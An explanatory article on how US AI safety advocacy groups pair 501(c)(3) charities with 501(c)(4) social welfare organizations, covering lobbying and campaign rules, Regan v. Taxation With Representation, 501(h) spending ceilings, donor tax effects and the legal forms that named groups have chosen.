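# Paired 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organizations in US AI safety advocacy

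## The two kinds of nonprofit and why a group may want both

Some American AI safety groups consist of two nonprofits with almost the same name. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The Center for AI Safety supports research, builds up the community of safety researchers and promotes safety standards, according to the terms of use that accompany its *Privacy Policy*. Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, advocates for public policies on AI. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists lobbying among the fund's main programs.

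The Center is a 501(c)(3) organization, or charity, and the Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization. The numbers refer to paragraphs of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute. The code exempts about thirty kinds of organization from income tax, each under different conditions. A charity and a social welfare organization form a pair when they share a mission and some leaders, staff or a name but remain separate legal entities.

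### Charities and social welfare organizations

Neither kind of organization generally owes federal income tax. They differ in what their donors get and in what they may do with the money. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a legal guide for Congress, covers most of the differences:

| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare organization, 501(c)(4) |
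|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Charitable, scientific, educational, religious and a few similar aims | Promotion of social welfare |
| Gifts | Deductible from the donor's taxable income | Not deductible as charitable gifts |
| Lobbying | Some, but not a "substantial part" of its activities | No limit, if it serves the organization's purpose |
| Supporting or opposing candidates | None | Some, if it is not the primary activity |

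AI safety research fits under the "scientific" and "educational" purposes that 501(c)(3) allows. The charity in a pair is a public charity, which draws its support from a variety of sources. Private foundations also fall under 501(c)(3), but they have few sources of money and generally owe a 20% tax on whatever they spend on lobbying.

The reason to want a charity is that donors can deduct their gifts to it. A donor who pays tax at 30% and deducts a $10,000 gift owes $3,000 less in tax, so the gift costs the donor $7,000. The same gift to a social welfare organization costs the full $10,000.

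A group may want a social welfare organization because it can lobby more than a charity can. A charity must keep its lobbying under a vague limit or, if it makes the 501(h) election, a fixed dollar ceiling. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets a social welfare organization lobby as its "sole or primary activity", provided the legislation bears on its programs. The IRS bars a charity that loses its status by lobbying too much from becoming a social welfare organization, so a group that expects to lobby heavily needs its second organization before it reaches the limit.

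Federal funding is another reason to keep research in the charity. Under the Simpson Amendment, part of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a social welfare organization that receives any federal grant, loan or award may not lobby, even with its own private funds. The Congressional Research Service report *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* says the ban does not appear to cover appeals to the public or the lobbying of state and local officials.

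### What counts as lobbying

Tax law defines lobbying more narrowly than ordinary speech, in which almost any meeting in a congressional office counts. Treasury's regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines direct lobbying as a communication with a legislator or legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A communication with an executive official who may help shape the legislation also qualifies, but only if its principal purpose is to influence that legislation.

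Grass roots lobbying is directed at the public and needs a third element, a call to action. The message might tell readers to contact a legislator, give a legislator's phone number, provide a petition, or name undecided committee members.

An AI safety group is lobbying if it writes to a senator asking for a vote in favor of a numbered bill that would require safety tests of large AI models. It is not lobbying if it sends the Commerce Department a comment on a proposed rule about AI chip exports, even a detailed and one-sided comment, because an agency is not a legislative body. In Treasury's own example, a group is not lobbying when it sends a state agency a full set of draft rules for licensing day care, one week after the legislature passed the licensing law. Even a letter asking a member of Congress to write to an agency about its proposed regulations is not lobbying. The Alliance for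 Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021), a fact sheet for nonprofits, also excludes executive orders and litigation from the definition.

The edges are less intuitive, and several of them run through territory that AI groups occupy:

- A bill need not exist yet. A newsletter that praises one state's AI law and urges readers elsewhere to ask their own legislators for the same thing is grass roots lobbying, because a specific proposal is enough.
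- A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation from the moment the President's representative begins to negotiate it. A general call for an international agreement on AI, with no talks under way, seems to fall outside that clause.
- Senate confirmations count. The IRS includes them in its definition of legislation, so urging senators to reject a nominee to run a technology agency is lobbying, although the nominee is not a candidate for election.

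Discussion of a broad problem, such as the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, is not lobbying if it does not address specific proposals. Nonpartisan analysis is also not lobbying. This is research that presents the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own view, and it can still conclude by favoring a bill.

These precise definitions apply only to charities that have made the 501(h) election. Other charities are subject to an older, looser Treasury definition, under which an organization lobbies if it "advocates the adoption or rejection of legislation". That definition does not mention a call to action. Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's white paper, counts publishing documents that advocate specific legislative action as lobbying under it. Chung adds that courts have found lobbying in articles that named no bill.

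InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, quotes a press release in which Nathan Calvin, as senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, thanked the California senators "who supported this pioneering bill" on AI safety. The quoted words express a view on specific legislation but do not ask anyone to act. They would probably not count as grass roots lobbying if they came from a charity that had made the 501(h) election, but they might well count if the charity had not made it. The Action Fund could publish them without settling whether they were lobbying, since it faced no limit on its lobbying.

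### What counts as campaign intervention

Charities face a stricter rule on campaigning than on lobbying. Congress limited their lobbying in 1934 and banned them from campaign activity in 1954, through a floor amendment by Senator Lyndon Johnson known as the Johnson Amendment. Unlike the lobbying limit, the ban has no "substantial part" allowance. According to the IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention*, a charity cannot "participate in, or intervene in" any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. A candidate is anyone who runs, or whom others propose, for an elective office at the national, state or local level.

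Endorsing a candidate or donating to a campaign clearly violates the ban on campaign activity by charities. Chung also describes less obvious cases, and an AI safety charity is most likely to run into trouble with voter guides. The IRS may see bias in a guide that covers only the issues its publisher cares about, or that compares the candidates' positions with the publisher's own. A scorecard that grades candidates on AI policy alone has both problems, even if it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. A charity may still take positions on policy, register voters without favoring a side, and host a debate open to every qualified candidate.

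A social welfare organization may endorse candidates. A Treasury regulation requires its primary purpose to be social welfare, and the Congressional Research Service concludes in *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* that campaign work therefore cannot be its primary activity. Election law also prohibits an incorporated group from contributing directly to a federal candidate, so it has to set up a political action committee to contribute. The definition of "primary" has been contentious for years. According to the Alliance for Justice's *Primer on Social Welfare Organizations* (2018), Congress stopped one effort to change it by including a rider in the 2016 spending law that kept the IRS from spending money on new rules that year.

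### Regan v. Taxation With Representation

The legal basis for pairing a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4) is the Supreme Court's decision in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). Taxation With Representation (TWR) promoted its view of the public interest in federal tax policy. It had two predecessors, a charity that published a journal and brought lawsuits, and a social welfare organization that lobbied. TWR planned to take over the work of both and applied to the IRS for recognition as a 501(c)(3). The IRS refused because lobbying would probably be a substantial part of TWR's work.

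TWR sued because it wanted to spend deductible gifts on substantial lobbying. It argued that the lobbying limit penalized speech that the First Amendment protects. It also argued that the limit violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because veterans' organizations could receive deductible gifts and lobby as much as they liked. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the First Amendment argument but accepted the equal protection argument. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both.

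Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, treated both tax benefits as subsidies. A tax exemption works much like a cash grant equal to the tax the organization would have owed. A deduction works like a government grant for part of the gift, such as the $3,000 that the donor of $10,000 saves. Congress gives the exemption to both kinds of nonprofit and reserves the second subsidy for charities that keep their lobbying small. Rehnquist reasoned that the government had not punished TWR for speaking. Congress "has simply chosen not to pay for TWR's lobbying", and earlier cases had settled that it did not have to. Congress could also rationally reward veterans for their military service with a subsidy that it withheld from others, and the benefit did not depend on what the veterans' groups said.

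The argument works only if TWR can still collect deductible gifts for its other work. Rehnquist wrote that it might do so by returning to the "dual structure it used in the past", provided that the charity did not subsidize the lobbying organization. TWR and some of its supporters feared that the IRS would make such an affiliate impossible in practice. The Court replied in a footnote that the IRS "apparently requires only" that the groups incorporate separately and have records that can show that deductible gifts do not pay for lobbying. It called this "not unduly burdensome". TWR had not complained about bookkeeping, so the Court described IRS practice as it understood it and did not have to decide how much separation the government could demand.

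Justice Blackmun, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, agreed with the result but thought the lobbying limit on its own would violate the First Amendment. A charity that lobbies too much loses deductible gifts for all its work, including research and education, so the limit does more than withhold a subsidy for lobbying. In the three justices' view, section 501(c)(4) solves this problem because the charity can lobby through an affiliate and keep its deductible gifts for its other work.

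Blackmun thought an affiliate solved the constitutional problem only if it could really speak for the charity. He wrote that if the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying, the First Amendment problems "would be insurmountable". He objected equally to any rule that would stop the affiliate from lobbying openly on the charity's behalf. A concurrence by three justices does not bind later courts, and one need not accept that the Constitution protects every form of common control. But all three also joined the main opinion, whose central claim is that the tax code leaves TWR free to raise deductible money for its nonlobbying work. That claim is hard to sustain if no affiliate can do the lobbying.

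### The no-subsidy principle

The rules on sharing staff, splitting costs and making grants within a pair all apply the principle from *Regan* that tax-deductible donations must not pay for activities a charity may not carry out.

A charity may still spend a limited amount of its deductible gifts on its own lobbying, and the Court spoke of keeping such gifts away from "substantial lobbying". But the charity may not quietly cover the costs of an affiliate that can lobby without limit, because its own limit would then mean nothing. If a charity paid the salary of its affiliate's lobbyist and recorded the cost as research, its donors' tax deductions would subsidize lobbying that Congress chose not to subsidize. Free office space or a researcher's unbilled hours would have the same effect on a smaller scale. Campaign intervention has no such allowance, so a charity may not do any. The principle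 does not apply in reverse, and nothing in the Court's reasoning stops a social welfare organization from spending its own nondeductible money on research.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor the Treasury appears to have changed these basic rules in 2025 or 2026. Treasury's detailed definition of lobbying was still in force in mid-August 2026. On 29 September 2026 the Treasury and the IRS published their list of 121 guidance projects for the following year. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) highlights those for exempt organizations, and none of the highlighted projects concerns lobbying or the 501(c)(4) form. The proposed regulations of September 2026 on eligibility for 501(c)(3) status deal with private schools with race-based policies, as Shaw (2026) reports in *Officials, law firms, oppose proposed private school exemption rules*.

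The campaign ban is less settled. In December 2024 the IRS was still defending it in court on grounds close to *Regan*, arguing that 501(c)(3) sets the terms of a subsidy and does not restrict speech, according to Thomson Reuters' *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case*. By July 2025 the agency had agreed to settle with the religious groups suing it. The settlement would have allowed some political speech during religious services, KPMG (2026) explains, but a federal court in Texas held that two statutes restricting suits over federal taxes barred it from approving the deal, and it dismissed the case on 31 March 2026. The religious groups appealed. Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department told the appeals court in September that it largely agreed with them.

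A win for the churches would not directly help an AI safety charity, since the settlement concerned worship services. The guidance plan could matter more because it includes a project on the campaign ban, and the plan's wording does not limit that project to churches.

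## Choosing between a charity, a social welfare organization and a pair

A group that works on AI policy can operate as a charity, as a social welfare organization or as a pair. Schadler and Ratliff (2024), in *The Connection*, a legal guide from the Alliance for Justice, compare what each form may do. In a pair, each organization remains bound by its own rules:

| | Charity alone | Social welfare organization alone | Pair |
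|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | Yes, but with nondeductible gifts | Usually in the charity |
| Lobbying | Up to a limit | No limit | Charity up to its limit, the other without one |
| Ballot measures | Count as direct lobbying | No limit | Large campaigns in the social welfare organization |
| Candidate questionnaires | Yes, if they favor nobody | Yes | Either |
| Endorsements | No | Yes, as a secondary activity | Social welfare organization only |
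| Funding a political committee | No | Yes | Social welfare organization only |
| Deductible gifts | Yes | No | To the charity only |
| Foundation money | Widely available | Scarce | Mostly for the charity |
| Donor privacy | Large donors' names go to the IRS but not to the public | Names go to neither, though state law may require disclosure | Each follows its own rule |
| Running cost | One set of books | One set of books | Two sets, plus the work of dividing shared costs |

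A founder should consider a group's planned activities before its funding. A group that plans modest lobbying and no campaigning for or against candidates can operate as a charity alone. If its plans exceed what a charity may do, the founder has to consider who the donors are and whether the group can afford to run two organizations.

### How much lobbying the group plans

Much of an AI policy group's work, including research, nonpartisan analysis and comments to agencies, does not count toward a charity's lobbying limit. Under *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, a charity that has made the 501(h) election also need not count technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing. For example, a researcher who answers a Senate committee's letter about testing AI models is not lobbying, even if the answer favors a bill. The request has to come from the committee or the legislature,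 so a call from one senator's aide would not be enough.

For what remains, the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a sliding scale. A charity that spends $7.16 million a year gets this ceiling:

| Part of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $5,660,000 | 5% | $283,000 |
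| **Total: $7,160,000** | | **$508,000** |

The charity may spend up to $127,000, a quarter of its $508,000 ceiling, on grass roots lobbying. It may instead spend the full $508,000 on direct lobbying.

The scale applies to "exempt purpose expenditures", which include administration and the lobbying itself but exclude the costs of a separate fundraising unit and payments to outside fundraisers. If $400,000 of the $7.16 million went to a fundraising unit, the ceiling would fall by $20,000. Large equipment counts only as it depreciates, so a charity that buys a computing cluster doesn't get the full increase in its ceiling in the first year.

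A $7.16 million charity doesn't need a second organization merely to employ a few lobbyists. Three full-time lobbyists at a full cost of $150,000 each would come to $450,000, which is under the $508,000 limit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. That figure probably comes from federal lobbying reports, which don't measure quite the same thing as the tax code.

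Mass advertising that urges voters to call their senators could quickly exhaust the $127,000 the charity may spend on grassroots lobbying. *The ABCs of 501(c)(4)s* (Ellis and Kingsley, 2020), a guide by two nonprofit lawyers, explains that appeals to voters about a ballot measure count as direct lobbying, because the voters are then the lawmakers. The charity could therefore put its full $508,000 into a campaign on an AI ballot measure.

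Suppose the charity raised an extra $2 million for the ballot measure and spent all of it. Its lobbying limit would rise by only $100,000 (5% of $2 million), to $608,000. The charity would exceed the limit by $1,392,000 and owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $348,000. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying exceeded 150% of its limits over a four-year period. It could run one such campaign in four years without reaching that threshold if it did little other lobbying, but a campaign every year would exceed it. A group that plans regular campaigns on this scale needs a social welfare organization.

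Starting a second charity would not raise the ceiling on lobbying spending, because section 4911 applies a single ceiling to two charities if their boards overlap enough to control each other's decisions on legislation, or if one's governing documents bind it to the other's decisions. The section combines only charities, so it does not add an affiliated social welfare organization's own lobbying to the charity's total. A charity's ceiling rises as its spending grows, but stops at $1 million, which it reaches when the charity spends $17 million a year. OpenAI alone spent $2.99 million on lobbying in 2025, according to the EA Forum post.

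All of this assumes the charity has made the 501(h) election. For a charity that hasn't, the statute sets no percentage limit on lobbying. Ellis and Kingsley think lobbying with 5% of spending is probably safe. They cite a 1955 appeals court decision that found 5% of an organization's time and effort insubstantial and a 1974 decision that found 16.6% of spending substantial. For the $7.16 million charity, 5% is $358,000. Between $1.5 million and $17 million of annual spending, the ceiling under the election is $150,000 higher than the 5% figure, and the two are equal only at $20 million.

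A charity can make the election by filing a one-page form at any time during the tax year. Volunteers' unpaid work then doesn't count toward its lobbying limit, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. A charity worried about that limit should normally file the form before considering a second organization. The exception is a charity that lobbies almost entirely through public appeals. If it spends $7.16 million a year, the election limits its spending on those appeals to $127,000, well below the $358,000 suggested by the 5% rule of thumb. But without the election, more of its publications would count as lobbying.

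### Whether it plans any candidate work

A group that plans to endorse even one candidate cannot operate only as a charity. A charity may send candidates a questionnaire and publish their answers if it avoids the kinds of bias the IRS looks for in voter guides, but it may not ask them to promise anything. *Non-Profit & Non-Partisan Training for Leagues in Challenging Times* (Joseph, 2025), a lawyer's presentation to the League of Women Voters, lists obtaining and publicizing candidates' pledges as political activity. An AI safety group that wants candidates to pledge support for mandatory model testing should seek those pledges through a social welfare organization.

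A 501(c)(4) organization has to keep its candidate work secondary, and lawyers disagree about how much is too much. *The Connection* (Schadler, 2018), an earlier edition of the Alliance for Justice guide, advised staying below 30 to 40% of the budget. Joseph gives a general range of 40 to 49% of annual activities. *Rules of the Game*, a podcast by Alliance for Justice lawyers (Ossenfort, Sourlis and Tu), describes an IRS safe harbor for organizations applying for 501(c)(4) status that keep candidate work below 40% of both spending and working time, including volunteers' time. The 40% limit is the sensible one to plan around because it comes from the IRS. Under it, an organization that spends $1 million a year would keep its spending on candidate work below $400,000.

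A social welfare organization also owes tax on its political spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller, so a young group with no investments would owe nothing. It may also set up a political committee and cover the committee's administrative costs, or give money to a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections but can't contribute to federal candidates. A group that exists mainly to elect people should be a political organization under section 527 from the start.

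### Who the donors are

If the planned work doesn't fit in a charity, the choice between a social welfare organization alone and a pair depends largely on who the donors are. The EA Forum post says that most private foundations, most donor-advised funds and corporate matching programs can't give significant amounts to social welfare organizations. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants.) Foundations can give to them for some purposes, but the rules deter many from doing so.

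A research group that gives up charity status to lobby may lose most of its potential income. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile built from IRS filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety, a charity, in 2023 and 2024. About $9.2 million came from one foundation, Good Ventures.

Individuals can give to either form, and what they lose is the deduction. Since 2026 a donor has been unable to deduct charitable gifts that fall within the first 0.5% of adjusted gross income, and the federal deduction saves a top-bracket donor at most 35 cents per dollar. The post works through the case of a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity:

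- The first $25,000 of the gift, 0.5% of income, is not deductible.
- The other $975,000 saves the donor 35%, or $341,250.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

The donor could give $658,750 to a social welfare organization at the same personal cost. State taxes can widen the gap, and the calculation doesn't cover gifts of stock. In the post's opposite example, an engineer earns $3 million and gives $15,000, exactly 0.5% of income. None of it is deductible, so the gift costs the same with either type of organization. That is true only if the engineer makes no other charitable gifts, because the 0.5% floor applies to the year's total charitable giving. An engineer who had already given $15,000 to other charities could deduct the next dollar.

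Joseph notes that one person can fund a social welfare organization indefinitely, whereas a public charity has to show broad support to keep its status. A group funded entirely by a few individuals who don't mind losing the tax deduction may not need a charity. Adding a social welfare organization achieves little if foundations will pay for everything, because it will have hardly any money to lobby with. A pair makes most sense for a group with both kinds of donor.

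Some donors also care about privacy. A charity reports its large donors to the IRS, which withholds the names from the public. But foundations list their grants on their own public returns, so a charity funded mainly by foundations has little donor privacy. A social welfare organization does not name its donors on its annual return, though the IRS can ask for the names and some states require disclosure for ballot or election work.

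Donor anonymity is a drawback for a movement that asks AI companies to be open. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, a social welfare organization that favors AI safeguards, for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without saying who donated the money.

### Whether the form matters more than the work

The EA Forum post urges individual donors to choose social welfare organizations over charities because charities have other sources of money. A commenter named Michael objected that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than the one between 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organizations. Michael pointed out that some charities do advocacy, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade and PauseAI US, and that lobbying is only one kind of advocacy.

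The post's author agreed but still thought the legal form was a useful shorthand, because it tells a donor who else can fund the work. An advocacy charity can at least apply to foundations. Michael replied that the advocacy charities on the list were also short of money, except perhaps MIRI, because most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk. Michael thought the 501(c)(4) form had a real structural disadvantage, but that this did not obviously explain which organizations were short of money.

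The post's evidence doesn't settle this. Its author searched the 2025 grants of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, and found three for policy work among 158. Another commenter named five policy grants of over $1 million that the search had missed. The author believed that all the recipients were charities, and had found only one notable grant to a social welfare organization, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. So charities that work on policy do get large grants, which fits the author's view that form matters. But several of the groups that the commenter named are research centers, and their grants are weak evidence of how a charity that campaigns would fare. A fair test would compare advocacy charities with social welfare organizations that run similar campaigns, and nobody in the exchange made that comparison.

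An individual donor can choose better by looking at the size of the tax effect. In the $1 million example, a dollar given to a social welfare organization has to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to a charity to make up for the lost deduction. For a donor below the 0.5% floor, who has no deduction to lose, it has to do only as much good. Donors often believe that activities differ by much more than this. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees are roughly five times as effective as gifts to the best social welfare organizations. This is one adviser's judgment, quoted in the post without verification. But if activities differ by anything like that much, Michael is right that an individual should choose the work first and then consider the tax cost of the organization's legal form.

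Michael's own giving follows that order. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael starts from the judgment that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. By contrast, a commenter on another forum post, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, thinks individuals generally do better to give to social welfare organizations. But even among these, the commenter found it hard to tell which most needed money or were best at advocacy.

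A foundation that can't easily fund a 501(c)(4) may turn down a project it would otherwise like. For founders who depend on such foundations, a group's legal form can matter as much as its activities.

### Whether the group can afford two organizations

A social welfare organization is fairly quick to form but expensive to run, and Schadler and Ratliff warn that having several organizations is not the best strategy for every group.

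The most obvious objection to a pair is the cost. Each organization needs its own books, bank account and annual return, and a pair usually needs a lawyer to draft the agreements between them. If a state or a funder requires audits, the pair may need two. Most of these costs are fixed, so a second organization that costs $40,000 a year to run is easier to justify if it spends $1 million on lobbying than if it spends $50,000. The start-up money is harder to find, because it should come from outside the charity.

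A pair also takes more staff time. The two boards have to meet separately, and employees who work for both organizations have to record which one they are working for. Joseph suggests assigning different people to each where possible, which limits most of the record-keeping to managers and support staff. A charity that lobbies already has to track its lobbying time, so some of this record-keeping isn't new.

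Running two organizations also creates more chances for error. In *The Pros and Cons of Setting Up a Related 501(c)(4) Entity*, an article from an accounting firm that advises on such structures, Feroz (2026) warns that poor separation can endanger both groups' tax exemptions. But Feroz also lists protecting the charity as an advantage, since the second organization takes over the work most likely to get a charity into trouble.

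The severity of the risk depends on what the social welfare organization does. Nonprofit Law Blog's *When Should a 501(c)(3) Consider Creating an Affiliated 501(c)(4)?* says that a charity must count a grant for its affiliate's lobbying as its own lobbying. By the same logic, a charity that accidentally paid one of its affiliate's lobbying bills would probably only use up some of its lobbying limit. Paying for an endorsement would be a violation at any amount, because a charity has no allowance for endorsements. A pair that lobbies but stays out of elections is therefore much safer than one that also takes part in them.

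Similar names are the hardest problem to solve. According to Joseph, people may blame a charity for its affiliate's political work even when the charity didn't fund it, and the public's impression of separation may matter as much as the reality. The EA Forum post recommends gifts to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but the post's donation link leads to the Center's own website, so a reader could easily be unsure which organization will receive the money. Separate websites, designs and email addresses reduce the confusion. A completely different name would remove most of it, but the new organization couldn't draw on the charity's reputation. Many groups want a single brand for that reason, and they have to accept some confusion.

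The two organizations may also compete for the same donors, a risk that Nonprofit Law Blog advises charities to consider before they start. Individuals who get little or no benefit from the charitable deduction are the obvious donors for the social welfare organization to approach.

These costs burden small groups most. A charity that spends $600,000 a year may spend up to $115,000 of it on lobbying, which is 20% of the first $500,000 plus 15% of the next $100,000. An example in Treasury regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, uses the same figures. Up to $28,750 of the total may go to grass roots lobbying. The $115,000 is enough for one full-time lobbyist at a cost of $100,000. It is 19% of the small charity's spending, compared with 7% for the $7.16 million charity.

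Suppose the group wants to spend $150,000 on direct lobbying, which is $35,000 over its ceiling. If a second organization costs $40,000 a year, it would cost more than the extra lobbying it allows, and the group would have to raise the money for both in nondeductible gifts.

The group has cheaper options. If it went over the limit, it would owe $8,750 in tax, but it would keep its exemption as long as its lobbying averaged no more than 150% of the limit, or $172,500 a year. In Treasury's example, a charity exceeds its limit in three years out of four and owes tax on the excess, but it keeps its exemption because its $420,000 in lobbying is only 118% of its combined limits of $355,000. A board may reasonably dislike planning to pay a penalty every year out of charitable gifts. The group could instead work with an existing social welfare organization. Schadler and Ratliff say that when members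 of an informal coalition each pay their own expenses, the other members' spending generally doesn't count toward a charity's limit.

The answer changes if the same group wants to spend the $150,000 asking the public to call their legislators, because it would then exceed its grass roots limit by $121,250. A second organization would be worth $40,000 a year if the group could find donors willing to pay for it without a tax deduction.

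## The forms US AI safety groups have chosen

American AI safety groups have chosen all three forms. The table lists the main groups as of late 2026 and the year each organization formed, if recorded.

| Group | Charity | Social welfare organization | Evidence for the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety: research, support for researchers | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (2023): lobbying | Own websites |
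| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Center for Responsible Innovation (2024): policy research, education | Americans for Responsible Innovation (2023): lobbying, political activity | Own websites, Form 990s |
| Humans in Control | Humans in Control (launched 2026): education, training, chapters | Humans in Control Action (year unknown): candidate work | Own announcement and donation pages |
| Alliance for Secure AI | The Alliance for Secure AI (unconfirmed) | The Alliance for Secure AI Action (active by 2025, form unconfirmed): lobbying | Lobbying report, which gives no tax status |
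| Public First Action | None known | Public First Action (2025): issue advocacy, funding of political committees | News reports |
| Secure AI Project | None known | Secure AI Project (2024): state and federal legislation | Form 990-EZ |
| Center for AI Policy | None known | Center for AI Policy (2023, mostly closed in 2025): federal legislation | Own website, IRS lists |
| PauseAI US | PauseAI US (by 2024): grassroots organizing, lobbying | Planned, with no sign that it opened | Own statements |
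| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Machine Intelligence Research Institute: research, advocacy | None known | Forum comment only |
| Encode, Future of Life Institute, AI Policy Network | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Donor lists only |

### Finding out which form a group has

The lists of groups that donors share are unreliable about legal form. PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international pause in the development of the most advanced AI, is a 501(c)(3) charity, but one list includes it among 501(c)(4) groups. The group announced on the funding platform Manifund that it had obtained its own 501(c)(3) status. *Tax deductible donations*, a guide from the movement's international organization, PauseAI Global, also describes PauseAI US as a 501(c)(3) and suggests it to American donors who want tax benefits. A donor who relied on the list would have wrongly assumed that a gift to the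 group was not tax-deductible.

PauseAI US's legal form is easy to mistake because the group lobbies openly. Its *Donate to help pause AI* lists lobbying and building a grassroots movement as the group's two main lines of work. But 501(c)(3) charities may lobby within limits, so lobbying alone doesn't show which form a group has.

IRS data are a better test. The agency keeps one list of organizations it treats as tax-exempt and another, Publication 78, of organizations that can receive tax-deductible gifts. According to Impala, a database for grantmakers, the Center for AI Policy is on the first list but not the second, as one would expect of a social welfare organization. The group's donation page confirms that it is one.

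An annual return usually shows a group's legal form too, though returns can contain mistakes. The Secure AI Project advocates laws that would require large AI developers to publish safety protocols and would protect whistleblowers. Siviq's *Secure AI Project*, a profile built from the group's 2024 return, lists it as a 501(c)(4). On the return, the group checked the box for a 501(c) organization other than a charity, but it also included Schedule A, on which charities show that they have broad public support. Social welfare organizations don't have to show this. The schedule is probably a preparer's error, and the checked box is better evidence of the group's form.

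Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Network are harder to classify. Donors generally treat Encode and the AI Policy Network as social welfare organizations and believe that the Future of Life Institute has an affiliated one, but these beliefs come from the same kind of list that misclassified PauseAI US. Anyone planning a large gift can check the recipient's status by asking for its exact legal name and looking that up in the IRS data, since a search for the familiar name may find only one of two paired organizations.

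### Groups that work on elections

Humans in Control gives the clearest reason for running two organizations. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 to build a grassroots movement for AI safeguards, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. In announcing the change, the group described itself as a hybrid. Its charity pays for public education, volunteer training, local chapters and other field work, while its social welfare organization pays for "candidate-facing work that the c3 cannot legally fund".

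Lobbying limits would not have forced the group to make this choice. In the near term, it wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take executive action on AI in early 2029. In the longer term, it wants an international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligent AI unless there is strong evidence that people can control it. Asking for either is not lobbying under tax law, at least until treaty negotiations begin.

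Humans in Control's election plan creates the difficulty. The group is organizing in states likely to vote early in the 2028 primaries, where volunteers can go to campaign events and ask candidates what they would do about AI. Only the 501(c)(4) organization could then favor the candidates who gave the best answers.

For now the group mostly recruits and trains volunteers, which the charity can fund. For example, it planned for volunteers around the country to give presentations on AI risks on 14 November 2026. But it tells donors that gifts to the social welfare organization are "currently especially useful" because they support work with candidates. The group has to raise this money, which is not tax-deductible, before the primaries begin.

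The group's legal entities are less clear than its division of work. A page on the donation platform Every.org lists Humans in Control as a 501(c)(3) and gives its tax number. Another page collects money for "Humans in Control Action", presumably the social welfare organization, without stating its tax status. Both pages describe the movement in almost the same words, so donors must tell them apart mainly by the word "Action". The charity's tax number falls between those of two groups formed in 2023, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation. If the IRS issued the numbers in order, the charity is an older corporation that Gates reused.

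Public First Action has no known charity of its own, and a charity could not legally do most of its known work. According to Wikipedia's *Public First Action*, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group in 2025. They formed it after the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that advocates less regulation of AI. Transformer reports that Public First Action funds three political committees: the nonpartisan Public First, the Democratic Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican Defending Our Values.

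Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Another $20 million had come from the AI company Anthropic, which barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. This restriction also helps the group, because under the IRS's 40% safe harbor, spending $20 million on other work allows it to spend about $13 million on candidate work.

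Public First Action is still linked to a charity through Carson, who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and of its charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). CRI could use tax-deductible donations to employ a researcher whose work interests Public First Action, without Public First Action setting up its own charity.

ARI also does candidate work, but it started later. ProPublica's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (ARI PAC)* shows that ARI's political committee filed its statement of organization in December 2024. By then ARI had been a social welfare organization for about a year, and it reported no campaign activity on its 2024 return. ARI may have planned to work on elections from the start, but it began with lobbying. In June 2026 the committee filed a financial report ahead of New York's 23 June primary (ARI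 PAC, 2026).

### Groups that lobby heavily

Carson and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. They added the charity the following year. The usual advice assumes the opposite order, in which an established charity considers creating a lobbying affiliate. ARI's founders also avoided one awkward step in that process, finding start-up money for the lobbying organization outside an existing charity.

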